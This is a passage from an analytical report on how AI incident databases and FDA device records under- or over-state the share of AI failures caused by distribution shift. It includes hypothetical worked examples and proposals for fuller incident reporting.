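Recalls involve fewer trivial faults, but their categories are no more specific. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's usual clearance route does not require prospective testing, and the researchers concluded that it "may overlook early performance failures", as quoted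 by the journalist Anuja Vaidya.

A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that devices with no information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Untested devices may have failed on patients unlike those in the development data, but companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless about their software, and ordinary bugs tend to surface in the first year too. One of the study's 27 broad problem categories covers all software, including AI, so it could include shift, programming errors and failed updates.

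### The range of figures

No sound overall percentage exists. The table gives the nearest figure from each kind of record.

| Record | Number examined | Nearest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, GMF labels | About 188 incidents | Generalization failure | 36% known, at most 49% with potential |
| AI Incident Database, older CSET labels | About 100 incidents | Robustness | 35% |
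| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 incidents | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% |
| FDA reports, 2015–2021 | 266 reports | Algorithm errors or faulty input data | 15% |
| *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* | 429 reports | Potentially related to AI | 25%, with another 34% unclear |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 reports | None | Not recorded |
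| FDA recalls | 182 recalls | Diagnostic or measurement errors | Most common cause |

The GMF share is approximate because the label counts are from 2026 and the figure of 188 is from 2024. If coders labelled more incidents after 2024, the true share is lower.

Every category in the table includes failures unrelated to shift, and categories left out of the table can include failures caused by it, so the percentages are neither upper nor lower limits on the share of failures that shift causes. Averaging them would not help, because the three classifications of the AI Incident Database partly cover the same events, and the sets of FDA reports may too. The two teams that arrived at 35% and 36% both worked mostly from public reports and may have coded many of the same incidents, so their similar figures may not be independent confirmation of each other.

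### How the records distort the share

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events in a year, and journalists are likelier to hear about some kinds than others.

| Cause | Events | Chance of press coverage | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Other technical faults | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Deliberate misuse | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Shift causes 30% of the harm but accounts for only 5% of the press reports (6 of 116). Without the development data, coders might recognise shift in three of the six. If they can give each incident only one label, they might file one of those three under user error, which leaves shift recorded in 2 of 116, or less than 2%. If misuse doubles the next year and nothing else changes, shift's recorded share falls to 1%.

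Coding can also overstate the share of failures caused by shift. A scheme that covers only technical failures would exclude the 80 cases of misuse. If its coders recognised three cases of shift and mislabelled half of the 30 other faults as shift, they would report a share of 50%. The same year's events could therefore produce a figure of 2% or 50%, depending on the coding rules.

It is reasonable to assume that failures caused by distribution shift are unlikely to get news coverage, because a cancer that a model missed looks like any other missed cancer, whereas a deepfake of a politician is made to be seen. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes another collection that starts from news events, and that collection probably under-records these failures too. Developers and users could fill the gap by reporting failures themselves, but *Who is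 Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that they report too little.

Mandatory reporting doesn't capture failures that nobody notices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be working well, or their errors may have gone unnoticed. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons hospital staff under-report problems with devices in general. They may not connect the harm with the device, they may not know how to report it, or reporting may not be customary where they work.

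Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to measure how many failures are silent, meaning that the operator's monitoring did not detect them. Of 36 verifiable public incidents, 53% were silent. This is weak evidence for a general rate because the sample is small and Bajaj uses "AI failure" loosely enough to include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. All 36 incidents became public, so the sample also excludes failures that nobody has discovered yet.

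The growth of misuse is well documented. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. The share that the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, as the MIT AI Risk Repository reports elsewhere. That doesn't mean that systems became more robust. Among the 988 incidents with MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, 283 involved malicious actors and 261 involved system failures or limitations. The tracker's fuller count, of roughly 1,200 incidents, has 426 and about 270. If the smaller set is an earlier version of the larger one, system failures became a smaller share of the total without becoming any rarer. (The classifier may also have changed between the two counts.)

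Generative AI adds to this effect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 incidents and attributed most of them to how people used the systems. GMF was designed for technical failures, and Paeth and colleagues accept that it does not cover deepfakes and other malicious uses.

Deciding what counts as one incident is also difficult. Paeth and colleagues note that a single entry can cover many similar events, such as an investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes. A model that lost accuracy at 200 hospitals might be one entry, while 200 deepfake scams could be 200 entries. Counting entries therefore gives too little weight to faults that repeat across many copies of the same system, and distribution shift tends to produce such faults.

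### What a report would have to contain

A coder could identify shift far more reliably if an incident report included the evidence that an investigator needs, such as a description of the development data and correct answers for a sample of recent cases. It should also give:

- the date and place of the event
- the equipment in use at the time, and the equipment that the developers had used to collect their data
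- every contributing cause, with the evidence for each and how certain it is
- how often people used the system, and over what period

Recording how many times each device is used would let analysts calculate a failure rate per use. Without that count, a widely used device that seldom fails can look worse than a rarely used one that often does.

Some of this information could come from routine reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any substantial change in training data or deployment conditions. These reports would show, before anyone was hurt, which devices were exposed to a known shift. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would miss changes manufacturers don't know about. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the more sensitive records and give them to investigators on request.

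Regulators would need to investigate only a random sample of reported incidents this thoroughly. If they examined 200 and found that shift had contributed to 60, the true share among reported incidents would probably lie between 24% and 37%. That estimate would be better than any figure available now, provided that most of the investigations reached a clear answer. To learn about unreported failures, regulators would also have to test a random sample of systems in use.
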